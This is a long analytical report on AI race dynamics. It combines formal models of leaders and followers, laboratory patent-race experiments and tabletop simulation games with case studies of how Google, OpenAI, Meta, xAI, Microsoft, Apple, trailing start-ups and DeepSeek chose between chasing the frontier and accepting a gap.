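In Gan's model, capability runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same computing power, research at level 1 is ten times as fast as at level 0. A leader at full speed covers the scale in 18 months, spending about 15 of them on the first half and only three on the second.

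The follower starts six months behind, when the leader's AI makes research only about 1.1 times as fast as the follower's does. Running Gan's equations forward with both sides at full speed puts the follower at about 0.36 when the leader reaches 1. By then the follower's lag has shrunk to a little under five months, but the leader's AI speeds up research more than four times as much as the follower's.

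The speed-up is an assumption. The leader's advantage will grow less if research still has to wait for chips, or for experiments that take weeks however clever the AI is. But copying might become harder if the leader's AI makes most of the discoveries and the leader doesn't publish them. The follower would then do worse than in Gan's calculation.

A follower's choice depends mostly on timing. Before the acceleration starts, the follower is close and a great deal may depend on being first, so both the contest formula and the patent race model predict hard competition. Once the acceleration is well under way, the follower is unlikely to become the favourite, and the same models predict that it gives up or looks for a way to stop the leader. A trailing developer that expects recursive self-improvement soon therefore has a reason to spend heavily now, even at a loss, while one that doesn't expect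 it can reasonably stay six months behind indefinitely. Two companies with the same gap and budget could sensibly choose opposite strategies because they hold different beliefs about the next two years.

### When staying out beats racing

Gan's paper also includes a simple comparison of racing and waiting, this time for countries. A country that waits while its rival develops AI keeps the value of survival but gets no control over the outcome. A country that races gets a share of control, but it pays for development and makes a catastrophe more likely for everyone. Gan uses the comparison to ask whether a country would really restart development after catching its rival cheating on a pause. It applies equally to a country deciding whether to start racing.

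In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 and full control a further 4. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country develops AI and 40% if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and waiting 0.2. A country that waits can expect $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 = 0.6$. One that races and expects a share $\chi$ of control gets

$$0.6\,(1 + 4\chi) - 0.8.$$

Gan assumes a share of one half, at which racing is worth 1.0 and beats waiting. Racing and waiting are worth the same at a share of one third. A country that expects a smaller share does better to stay out and accept that its rival will be in charge.

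That threshold is sensitive to the payoffs. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, racing is worthwhile for any country that expects more than a sixth of it. Describing AI as the key to world power therefore draws in weaker countries that would otherwise stay out. Racing becomes less attractive if a country gets something by waiting. If the leader promises a tenth of the control to a rival that doesn't race, the rival needs to expect about 47% of it before racing is worthwhile.

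Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, so these thresholds should not be read as estimates for the United States and China. The calculation also does not account for the risk that the leader breaks its promise of a tenth after winning, when the country that waited can no longer enforce it. A follower that doubts the promise should treat the tenth as worth nothing, which returns its threshold to a third.

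## What experiments and simulation games show

Economists have tested several of these models by paying people to play them. Each subject takes the part of a firm, decides how much to invest while ahead, level or behind, and keeps what the firm earns. The experimenter sets the prize, the costs and the gap, so if followers invest less than leaders, it isn't because they have less money or worse staff. AI policy researchers have also run simulation games in which teams play governments and companies. These games are closer to the real situation, but it is harder to tell what caused the players' behaviour.

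### Followers that keep going

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a version of the patent race in which a follower two steps behind drops out. Each of 94 subjects played ten races against randomly chosen opponents, for a total of 470 races. A race ended when a player reached 16 knowledge points, and the winner received 20 units of laboratory money, worth five Canadian dollars. In each round, a player could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 units, or two points for 0.8 units. If both players invested, each got an extra point to represent what firms learn from each other's research. Some pairs started level and others two or four points apart, and the races were either long (starting near zero) or short (starting at eight points or more).

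If the follower drops out at the start, as predicted, the leader should buy one point a round until it wins. Level players should each buy two points a round, which is expensive. In a long race that starts level, each player should end up with 5.2 units, while a leader with a two-point head start and no active opponent should end up with 17.2 units.

As theory predicted, level players invested the most, then leaders, then followers. Players who started ahead won about 95% of the time. But followers did not quit. The table shows the average number of points players bought per round.

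| Position at the start of the round | Group 1: long races, played first | Group 1: short races, played second | Group 2: short races, played first | Group 2: long races, played second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.63 | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.68 |
| Ahead | 1.58 | 1.62 | 1.47 | 1.36 |
| Behind | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

Some of the followers in the table were only one point behind, and theory allows them to gamble on catching up, so the predicted average for followers is a little above zero. Subjects also seemed to be still learning, since followers in both groups invested less in the second half of the session, though the drop in the first group could be chance. With more practice, followers might have come closer to quitting, as theory predicts. Leaders with a safe gap should have bought one point a round, but they averaged about one and a half, probably because their opponents were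 still in the race. A follower that keeps investing can therefore cost the leader money even if the follower loses.

Staying in the race was a poor investment for followers. If they won the 5% of races that leaders didn't, their chance of winning was worth about 1 unit per race, but even the cheapest way of investing in every round of a long race cost 1.2 to 1.4 units. However, 1.4 units is only 35 Canadian cents, and a subject may be willing to pay that to avoid sitting idle until the race ends. Shareholders can stop a company from spending billions on a hopeless race, while security services' warnings about a rival may push a government to continue.

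The extra point for mutual investment also complicates the comparison with AI. After rounds in which both players invested, followers bought about one point more than they otherwise did. Kassab and Xie conclude that learning from a rival encourages investment. But followers get the extra point only if they have just invested, so the result may just reflect that people who invest in one round tend to invest in the next. The leader gets the same extra point, so learning from each other never narrows the gap in the game. In AI, the follower has more to copy than the leader does, which gives it a better reason to keep investing than these subjects had.

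### When progress depends on luck

In the model by Harris and Vickers, where each step involves chance, a follower eases off gradually and the leader always tries harder than the follower. Zizzo (2002) tested this model in *Racing with uncertainty* and found little support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. If followers were giving up, a widening gap should have moved the race towards monopoly, but it did not. Players who were level invested more as they neared the finish, which fits the model, but so did players in general, so being level may not have mattered.

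Luck may explain why Zizzo's followers were less likely to give up than those in the Canadian experiment, where a given investment always produced the same progress. A player who could get lucky next round has a reason to stay in the race. This is only a guess, since the two experiments differ in other ways too. But it matters for AI because the results of training a new model also depend partly on luck, so a developer that has just had a bad release can reasonably hope that the next one will go better.

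AI developers also don't stop after one prize. Kassab and Xie describe an experiment by Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) on patent races that continue indefinitely and award prizes along the way. Its subjects reacted less to changes in the rules than standard theory predicts. A theory in which people make mistakes, but make them less often when they would lose more, fitted their behaviour better. Under that theory, a follower may well keep investing when the expected loss is small, even though someone who calculated perfectly would quit.

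### Fiercer competition, and offers to cooperate

The step-by-step model, in which a follower must catch up with the leader before it can overtake, has done better in laboratory experiments. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) varied how much two firms earned when they were level, with lower earnings representing fiercer competition. When these earnings fell, level firms invested more and followers invested less, as the model predicts.

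This is stronger evidence than the British patent data because the experimenters changed the level of competition themselves and could see how much each follower invested. It supports the prediction that a price war among equally good AI models would discourage trailing developers from trying to catch up. A laboratory experiment can establish the direction of such an effect, but not how much Meta or Alibaba would cut its budget.

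In an experiment by Silipo (2005), also summarised by Kassab and Xie, players could cooperate instead of racing by choosing their research investment jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, but they tended to stop cooperating as the finish approached. If AI developers behave similarly, an agreement will be easier to reach while the gap is small, and harder to keep once a decisive system seems near. The players had no inspectors and no government to enforce a contract, so the experiment is evidence about the temptation to defect but not about whether enforcement could overcome it.

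### Being slightly behind

Jonah Berger and Devin Pope argued in 2011 that being slightly behind makes people try harder. They drew on a laboratory task and on professional and college basketball, where teams narrowly behind at half-time won more often than expected. Several trailing AI developers are only weeks or months behind, so if the claim were true in general, one would expect them to try hardest to catch up.

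The finding has not held up well. Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2020) looked for the same effect in other sports. A team's chance of winning normally rises steadily with its margin at half-time. If being slightly behind motivated teams, that pattern would break where a deficit turns into a lead. The published version of the paper, *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, reports no such effect in large samples of Australian football, American football and rugby matches. In basketball, the effect appeared in men's professional games from the years that Berger and Pope had studied, but not in other years, college games or the women's professional league. When Klein Teeselink and colleagues pooled the results, they could not rule out an effect of zero, so the original basketball result looks like chance.

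But winning is an imperfect measure of effort. If a close score makes both teams try harder, neither gains an advantage, so the results don't show the effect. Unlike a basketball team, a company can also quit the race or sell a cheaper product instead. The sports data therefore remove the best-known reason to expect that a company four months behind invests more because the gap is small, but they don't rule it out.

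### Putting people in the rival's seat

A follower cannot steal from the leader or attack it in any of these experiments, but Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI, allows both. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, every team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some moves secret even afterwards. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. Research gradually unlocks more advanced technologies, ending with what the designers call radically transformative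 AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

Most games had 8 to 12 players. The groups included university courses, student societies, think tanks, four groups from AI companies and two from insurers. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. The players were mainly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones, so the Chinese teams' decisions are better evidence of how Westerners expect Beijing to act than of how it would act.

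The findings come from three facilitators, who had also helped design the game. Each listed the patterns he remembered, and the three then grouped and discussed them. They kept written records for only 17 of the 43 games. When they say something happened "often", they are giving a shared impression rather than a count.

### What trailing teams did

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve groups of recurring behaviour, none of which involves a team settling for second place. Trailing teams mostly tried to catch up with the leader or stop it.

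Theft was one of the most common ways to catch up. Teams stole model parameters or research secrets, usually by hacking and sometimes by bribing employees. Surprisingly often, one side led in AI research while the other led in hacking, so a successful theft late in the game could erase a lead that had taken years to build. Teams that had neglected security learned of this risk too late to respond. Partly because of theft, several teams often reached transformative AI on the final turn. The follower had then caught up, but this did little for safety, because each team rolled separately for safety and one unsafe system was enough to ruin the outcome for everyone.

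Trailing teams that could not catch up sometimes attacked the leader. In quite a few games, the runner-up, usually a government together with its national company, tried to stop the leader from completing transformative AI. Both American and Chinese sides did this. Most attacks seem to have been hacking, but some were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories because it was short of computing power. This set the American companies back considerably, although chip supply disruptions generally slowed AI progress without stopping it.

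The facilitators think fear of the leader's victory drove these attacks. A government that expects a rival's AI to end its independence has little to lose by striking first. The facilitators came to believe that a prior agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy was critical to a good outcome. Although committed to Western values, they also became more willing to accept a Chinese win, especially with such a guarantee in place.

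This fits the formal models in which a follower's willingness to stay behind depends on what it expects to receive if the leader wins. It also raises the same problem of trusting the winner's promise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that the parties might have to build safeguards into the AI systems and inspect each other's development to confirm that the safeguards are there. Rivals would then have to cooperate on their most sensitive technology to a degree that the facilitators consider unprecedented.

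### When teams made deals

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop transformative AI jointly. Players often began to negotiate only near the end, when one side was close to transformative AI, and they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both governments. Hasty deals often collapsed into hacking or military conflict within minutes. Games went best when teams recognised the danger early, spent several turns building trust, and then signed agreements with strict verification. Pausing before anyone reached transformative AI also tended to improve the outcome.

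No team that had such a system ready delayed deploying it, although the facilitator in almost every game offered the option of a delay because of safety concerns. This resembles Silipo's finding that cooperation breaks down towards the finish. Real negotiators may be more patient than players with an afternoon to finish a game, but both results suggest that a follower should be most suspicious of an agreement that depends on the leader's restraint in the last months.

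After an agreement to slow down, at least one team with substantial research capacity usually defected. A company might, for example, sign a treaty against advancing the frontier and then continue in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't separate defections by leaders from defections by followers, so the games can't be used to tell which side is less reliable. Either way, the defections give a trailing party a reason to demand inspections before it accepts a gap. American elections give it another, because when the presidency changed party in the games, the new president's team often abandoned its predecessor's strategy and agreements.

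The rules encourage some of this conduct. Teams have scores for military and hacking strength, and a government can win partly by raising them, so attack is an obvious use for them. The game also has a last turn, after which players don't face the consequences of a war. To test an agreement, the facilitator may ask each team in secret whether it will comply or defect, which reminds players that cheating is possible. The designers also chose to make AI advance faster than they expected at the time, and to make companies outpace governments that fail to act.

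For these reasons, the number of wars and broken treaties in the games doesn't show how likely they are in reality. The games are more useful for finding moves that the economic models leave out. In many separate games, informed people playing the weaker side thought of stealing the leader's model, sabotaging its research and cutting off its chips.

The game is least informative about the choice to accept second place and build a business on it. Its companies are giants such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, and no team represents a company like DeepSeek or Moonshot. The facilitators acknowledge that the game handles start-ups and developers of open-weight models poorly. In early versions, the designers added teams that had no advanced research of their own and no power to regulate it, but these teams had few moves and rarely affected the outcome.

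## How trailing companies outside China have behaved

Nearly every company outside China that fell behind and had tens of billions of dollars to spend has tried to catch up. Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all did so. Microsoft said at first it preferred to be second, but changed course once its contract with OpenAI let it compete. Most developers that gave up building frontier models were start-ups with far less money. Apple is the main exception, since it could have paid for a serious attempt but chose to use Google's models.

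### Google and OpenAI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using a kind of neural network that Google researchers had invented five years earlier. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that Google was nevertheless unprepared for the race. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and put them to work on the Gemini models. Its parent company, Alphabet, raised its capital spending from about $32 billion in 2023 to about $91 billion in 2025. Most of that spending goes on data centres and the machines in them.

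Google took three years to catch up with OpenAI. Albergotti (2025), in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*, reports that Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's best models on several important benchmarks in November 2025. By then the Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, though ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

Siegler wrote in August 2026 that Google had fallen behind again, probably through some mixture of internal politics, lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI. That autumn Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. The fourth, Neon, replaced a model less than two months old. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports a score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, which Zvi Mowshowitz notes is one point behind OpenAI's best model and four behind Anthropic's. Google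 could pay for both attempts to catch up out of its advertising profits, so it never had to persuade outside investors that the next one would work.

OpenAI has no such income. When Gemini 3 took the lead, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees to set other projects aside and improve ChatGPT, according to press reports of his memo. Three weeks later, OpenAI narrowly led Epoch's index again.

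OpenAI has found Anthropic harder to catch. In April, Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly misses key internal revenue* that OpenAI had lost ground to Anthropic in programming and to Google among consumers, and had missed its own targets for revenue and users. It had committed to spend $600 billion the year before. By December its computing commitments were about $750 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That is 15 times its annualized revenue, which was $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below plan.

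People familiar with the figures blamed the shortfall largely on the weak reception of GPT-6.2, though that model is close to the frontier. Mowshowitz writes that its Astra version matches Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and is three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index. If the insiders are right, a small capability gap was enough to stop OpenAI's growth, which gives a company in its position a strong reason not to accept one. Price cuts may also have contributed. The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both lowered prices on some models, which can hold revenue down even if no customer leaves.

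OpenAI had wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion but is now raising $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it can keep chasing Anthropic for some time, but its investors may eventually decide how long. It is also preparing models for specialized markets such as cybersecurity and selling more advertising in ChatGPT, which would bring in revenue that depends less on having the best general-purpose model.

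### Meta

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception, according to Liberal.gr's *Meta*. In June it gathered its AI teams into Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs and controls the company, personally recruited researchers for it. Meta's capital spending rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026) reports that the company expects to spend between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. That is more than half of its annualized third-quarter revenue.

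In October 2025, Zuckerberg said he wants Meta to build early because people disagree about when superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability) will arrive, and it could be soon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Forecasts Bigger Capital Costs Next Year*. He said that if it takes longer, Meta can use the computing power in its advertising business, and in the worst case it can slow its building for a while. The Standard's *Musk defends AI ambitions as IPO reveals trouble* reports that by May 2026 he had also told shareholders Meta could sell surplus capacity as cloud services.

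In the contest models, the loser recovers none of its spending. Meta expects to recover a good part of its money even if it never leads, so a large investment costs it less than the headline figure.

Shareholders were less sure about the spending than Zuckerberg. Meta's share price fell 8% after its October 2025 spending forecast and about 5% after it raised its forecast in April 2026, as Newsmax's *Meta Lifts Capex Forecast, Doubles Down on AI* (2026) reports. Zuckerberg went ahead with the spending both times. Meta is now creating a class of non-voting shares, which it can use to raise money without weakening his control.

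The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, ten months after the reorganisation, and on Epoch's index it was about two months behind Anthropic. In October 2026 Meta's leaders claimed that the next model, Muse Wonder, matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in programming and in financial and legal questions. The Business Times treated the claim as not yet confirmed by outside testers, and by mid-November Anthropic had a newer model.

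Meta also has a popular product, the Muse agent, which shops and makes appointments for its users. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used it in its first six weeks, but it earns almost nothing so far. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* cites a Deutsche Bank analyst who estimates Muse's 2030 revenue at between $2.4 billion and $36 billion. Meta has therefore closed most of the gap, but nobody yet knows whether that was worth the cost.

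### xAI and the rent on a data centre

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and tried to catch up by building faster than anyone else. Semafor's *Elon Musk is winning the AI race* reports that xAI built Colossus, a Memphis data centre with 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI models), in 121 days. To avoid waiting for a full grid connection, Musk installed 20 gas turbines without applying for permits. He wrote that being faster than any other AI company was "the only way to catch up".

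This worked briefly. Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index in July 2025, but GPT-5 passed it a month later, apparently with far less computation.

xAI had trouble using the chips it had. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg and The Information, says that the company tried to link three sites into one training cluster. Signals took too long to travel between them, and the mixture of older and newer chips at the first site made the fast chips wait for the slow ones. The chips in Colossus did useful work at about 11% of their theoretical maximum, compared with 40% at rival laboratories, so each chip did little more than a quarter of the work that a rival would have got from it. The contest model with three equal leaders predicts that a developer this inefficient gives up, though xAI's newer sites have more uniform hardware and probably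 do better.

Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026. In May, SpaceX leased all of the first Colossus site to Anthropic, which Musk had called "evil" earlier that year, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at two sites, or roughly $3,850 per GPU. Three months of that rent exceeds the $3.2 billion of revenue that the prospectus showed for xAI and the social network X together. They had a combined operating loss of $6.4 billion.

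Google became the second of the leaders to rent machines that a trailing rival had built to overtake them. International Business Times UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reports a fee of $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029.

It is unclear whether Musk still intends to close the gap. "I will never give up. Never," he wrote in May. In August he renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to a New York Times report cited in TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*. He may have been announcing a decision, joking or trying to shame the staff. Other reports are mixed. Musk reportedly told employees that revenue per GPU mattered more than benchmark results, and in November the company broke up its 60-person image and video team. But it also moved engineers from another project to work on Grok's core abilities.

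SpaceX's accounts don't show whether it is trying to close the gap either. Its AI division invested $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the division's revenue, but SpaceX can use new data centres to train Grok or rent them out. Either side can end Anthropic's lease of SpaceX chips with 90 days' notice, so Musk could take the chips back. The rent works like the second prize in the contest model, so it gives SpaceX less reason to compete for first place.

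### Microsoft and Mistral

In April 2025 Microsoft seemed to be the clearest example of a rich company that had chosen to trail. NBC San Diego reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, described its strategy as playing "a very tight second". Microsoft would build models three to six months behind the frontier, because waiting was cheaper and let it concentrate on particular uses. It already had access to OpenAI's models, so it could sell the best ones without making them.

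Seven months later, Suleyman gave a different account. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). The contract also capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. The contract had largely required the approach that he presented as a strategy in April.

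Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025. It gave Microsoft 27% of OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and the right to pursue general intelligence on its own, according to The News International's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft is building its own AI superintelligence*. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team within weeks. By April 2026, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman was aiming to reach the state of the art by 2027, and he said "We must deliver the absolute frontier" in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026).

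Microsoft started far behind. TechSpot's *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from OpenAI* (2025) reports that its first large in-house model came 13th in a public ranking by users in August 2025. Microsoft had trained it on about 15,000 GPUs, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for Grok. In June 2026 Microsoft released its first reasoning model, which was about level with DeepSeek's V3.2, then six months old, according to The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026). Distilling other companies' models would be the cheapest way to catch up, but Suleyman told Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* that he does not allow it and that Microsoft has the resources to catch up anyway.

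In October 2026 Microsoft finished pretraining a much larger model, MAI-Base-2. Suleyman told staff that it beat the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). The comparison deserves some caution because Microsoft made it in private, it covers only the first stage of training, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 the month before.

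The scale of the training run suggests that Microsoft is pursuing the frontier cautiously. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that Microsoft used 16,000 GPUs for 38 days. The chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX could supply the same number of chip-days in less than two days, though the two fleets contain different chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tells investors that every model is replaceable. He said in July that a small in-house model did the most common tasks in Excel about as well as GPT-5.6 for much less money. So Microsoft wants its own frontier model, but its products don't depend on getting one. That gives it a stronger bargaining position with OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not Suleyman succeeds.

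Mistral, a French company founded in 2023 by former Google and Meta researchers, combines the two strategies on a much smaller budget. It keeps training large general-purpose models, most recently Mistral Large 4, and advertises them as frontier AI. But much of its appeal to European companies and governments comes from being non-American and letting customers run many of its models on their own machines, rather than from capability. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025. Meta's capital spending in 2026 is more than that every week, so Mistral could hardly catch up with the leaders through spending. Whatever it hopes for, it seems to be accepting the capability gap.

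### The companies that stopped

Three American start-ups stopped trying to build frontier models in 2024, each after a larger company hired its founders and paid to license its technology. Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of Inflection, and other researchers from the company in March. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and several of its co-founders in June, and Google rehired the founders of Character.AI in August.

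Inflection was not far behind when it stopped. Less than two weeks before the deal, it had announced a model that it said came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 and took 40% of the computing power to train. It had also raised $1.3 billion the year before, but it lacked a business that could pay for future models. Adept acknowledged the same problem, saying in its announcement that building its own general models would have required a great deal of attention to fundraising.

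These start-ups stopped competing, but their founders remained ambitious, and many of the people who had worked on the models joined companies that could afford to continue. Suleyman went on to lead Microsoft's effort to catch up, and Noam Shazeer of Character.AI returned to Google to help lead the work on Gemini.

Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German start-up Aleph Alpha, said in 2024 that a European language model was not enough to sustain a business, and the company turned to helping firms and public authorities use AI, including other developers' models. Cohere, in Toronto, chose business customers much earlier. It sells models that a bank can run privately on a few chips, and does not try to build the most capable one. Of the start-ups, Cohere comes closest to having planned to be behind. But it could not have afforded to compete for the most capable model, so its plan is weak evidence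 of what it would do with Meta's money.

### What separates pursuit from acceptance

| Company | Main source of money | Computing power | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising and cloud profits | Mostly its own | Pursuit |
| Meta | Advertising profits | Mostly its own | Pursuit |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | Mostly rented | Pursuit |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Investors, satellites and rent | Its own | Pursuit, with many chips rented out |
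| Microsoft | Software and cloud profits | Mostly its own | Behind under contract, then pursuit |
| Mistral | Investors and customers | Small | Mostly acceptance |
| Cohere, Aleph Alpha | Investors and customers | Small | Acceptance |
| Inflection, Adept, Character.AI | Investors | Mostly rented | Exit |
| Apple | Profits from devices | Little for large models | Acceptance |

Every company in the table that kept seriously trying to close the gap could raise or earn tens of billions of dollars, while Apple was the only one that could among those that accepted the gap or left. Semafor wrote in September 2024 that most of OpenAI's independent competitors had already folded, scared off by billion-dollar costs and uncertain returns. The simplest explanation for why the start-ups gave up is therefore that they could not afford to continue, and nothing in their behaviour contradicts it.

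Income from other businesses matters most to an AI developer after a failure. Meta could treat Llama 4 as a temporary setback because advertisers kept paying. A start-up with a similar disappointment would have had to explain it to investors at its next funding round, as OpenAI now has to do with GPT-6.2.

A trailing developer with many chips can keep trying to catch up for longer than one with few. It also earns more if it stops and leases them out, because the leaders are so short of computing power that they pay well for a rival's. As long as Anthropic gets more out of a GPU than SpaceX does, there is a price at which both gain from SpaceX leasing its GPUs to Anthropic.

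Trailing companies express the belief that the winner takes most less often than one might expect. Zuckerberg comes close when he argues for building early so that Meta is ready if superintelligence arrives soon. Suleyman told Semafor that less than 1% of the world uses programming and reasoning models, which leaves plenty of untapped markets, yet he is still trying to catch up. A company can thus pursue the frontier because it thinks the market has room for several leaders.

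Who controls a company may also affect whether it tries to close the gap. Zuckerberg and Musk can overrule their shareholders, and Google's founders hold a majority of its votes. Apple and Microsoft have no such owner. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence, and Microsoft's recent turn toward closing the gap is evidence against this explanation.

These comparisons rest on about a dozen companies, and anyone sorting them in December 2026 already knows how they have fared. If Muse Spark had failed and Meta had begun renting out its data centres, Meta would appear in the table beside xAI. The comparisons also leave out companies that considered entering the race but never did, which makes pursuit look more common than it is. The evidence about motives comes from interviews, earnings calls and leaked messages, and the people who produced them had their own purposes. Taking their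 explanations at face value can badly mislead an observer, as Suleyman's remarks of April 2025 show.

### Rich companies that stayed behind

Apple is the best evidence that a company can afford to try to close the gap and choose not to. In its 2025 financial year it made more than $100 billion in profit and put less than $13 billion into capital spending, under a fifth of what Meta spent. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini. Press reports put the price at about $1 billion a year, less than 1% of what Meta plans to invest in 2026.

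But Apple accepted the gap at the frontier only after a disappointing attempt of its own. It had promised a much better version of its assistant, Siri, and postponed it in March 2025 because its own technology was not reliable enough. It then turned to Google, while continuing to train smaller models that run on its phones. Apple always spent far less than it could have on trying to close the gap.

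Amazon is a less certain case. Siegler reports that the chief executives of Amazon and Microsoft both said in 2026 that they were comfortable with other companies leading. Both companies still had teams working on frontier models, but he thinks they worked less vigorously than their rivals and mainly want to direct each customer to a suitable model at a good price. Both own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, so they profit whichever of the two is ahead.

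Apple, Amazon and Microsoft all had secure access to a leader's models through a contract or a stake while they stayed behind. Such access makes a gap easier to accept, because the company can offer its customers the better model. But access alone doesn't make a company accept a gap. Google owns part of Anthropic and still competes with it at full strength, and Microsoft set out to build its own frontier models even though its licence to OpenAI's technology runs until 2032.

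How much AI threatens a company's existing business may explain the difference better. Apple sells phones, and a phone can run an assistant built on any company's model. Microsoft sells office software, and AI agents may do much office work without it. By June 2026, Microsoft's shares had fallen 16% that year as investors worried that competitors were taking business from it.

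## How Chinese developers have behaved

People who speak of "China" in the AI race usually merge three kinds of actor. Laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai do little except build models. Large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei build models or chips alongside other businesses. The state regulates all of them and owns shares in some. The heads of the laboratories mostly say they want to reach the frontier, and their conduct is consistent with that. The large firms say much the same but need most of their computing power to serve customers. Beijing spends heavily on chips and on spreading AI through industry, but its interest in having the most capable model is less clear. Since October 2022 all of them have had to work around American export controls, which bar Nvidia and other companies from selling China their best AI chips.

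### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that "Chinese AI can't be in the position of following forever". He thought the gap that mattered was between originality and imitation, not the year or two by which others said China trailed the United States. Most Chinese companies at the time copied the design of Meta's Llama models and built applications on top. Liang thought that was reasonable for anyone who wanted a product quickly, but he wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI), so his researchers redesigned the model.

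Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, estimated that China's best developers needed four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same results. He thought their weaker designs and training doubled the amount they needed, and that getting less out of their data doubled it again. DeepSeek had no plans to raise money at the time. Liang said that money had never been its problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was.

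Two years later he did raise money. The business newsletter The Low Down reports that DeepSeek's first outside round, in May 2026, brought in 50 billion yuan, 40% of it from Liang himself. A later round raised about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) and left him with 67.4% of the company, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*. That stake lets him keep trying to build frontier models even if other shareholders lose patience, as Zuckerberg can at Meta.

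In July 2026, a transcript of Liang Wenfeng's May meeting with investors spread on the Chinese internet. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reprinted it with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it, and that software had transcribed and edited the recording, so names and numbers may be wrong. The core of the transcript is probably genuine, because Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported a month before the leak that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was still committed to AGI.

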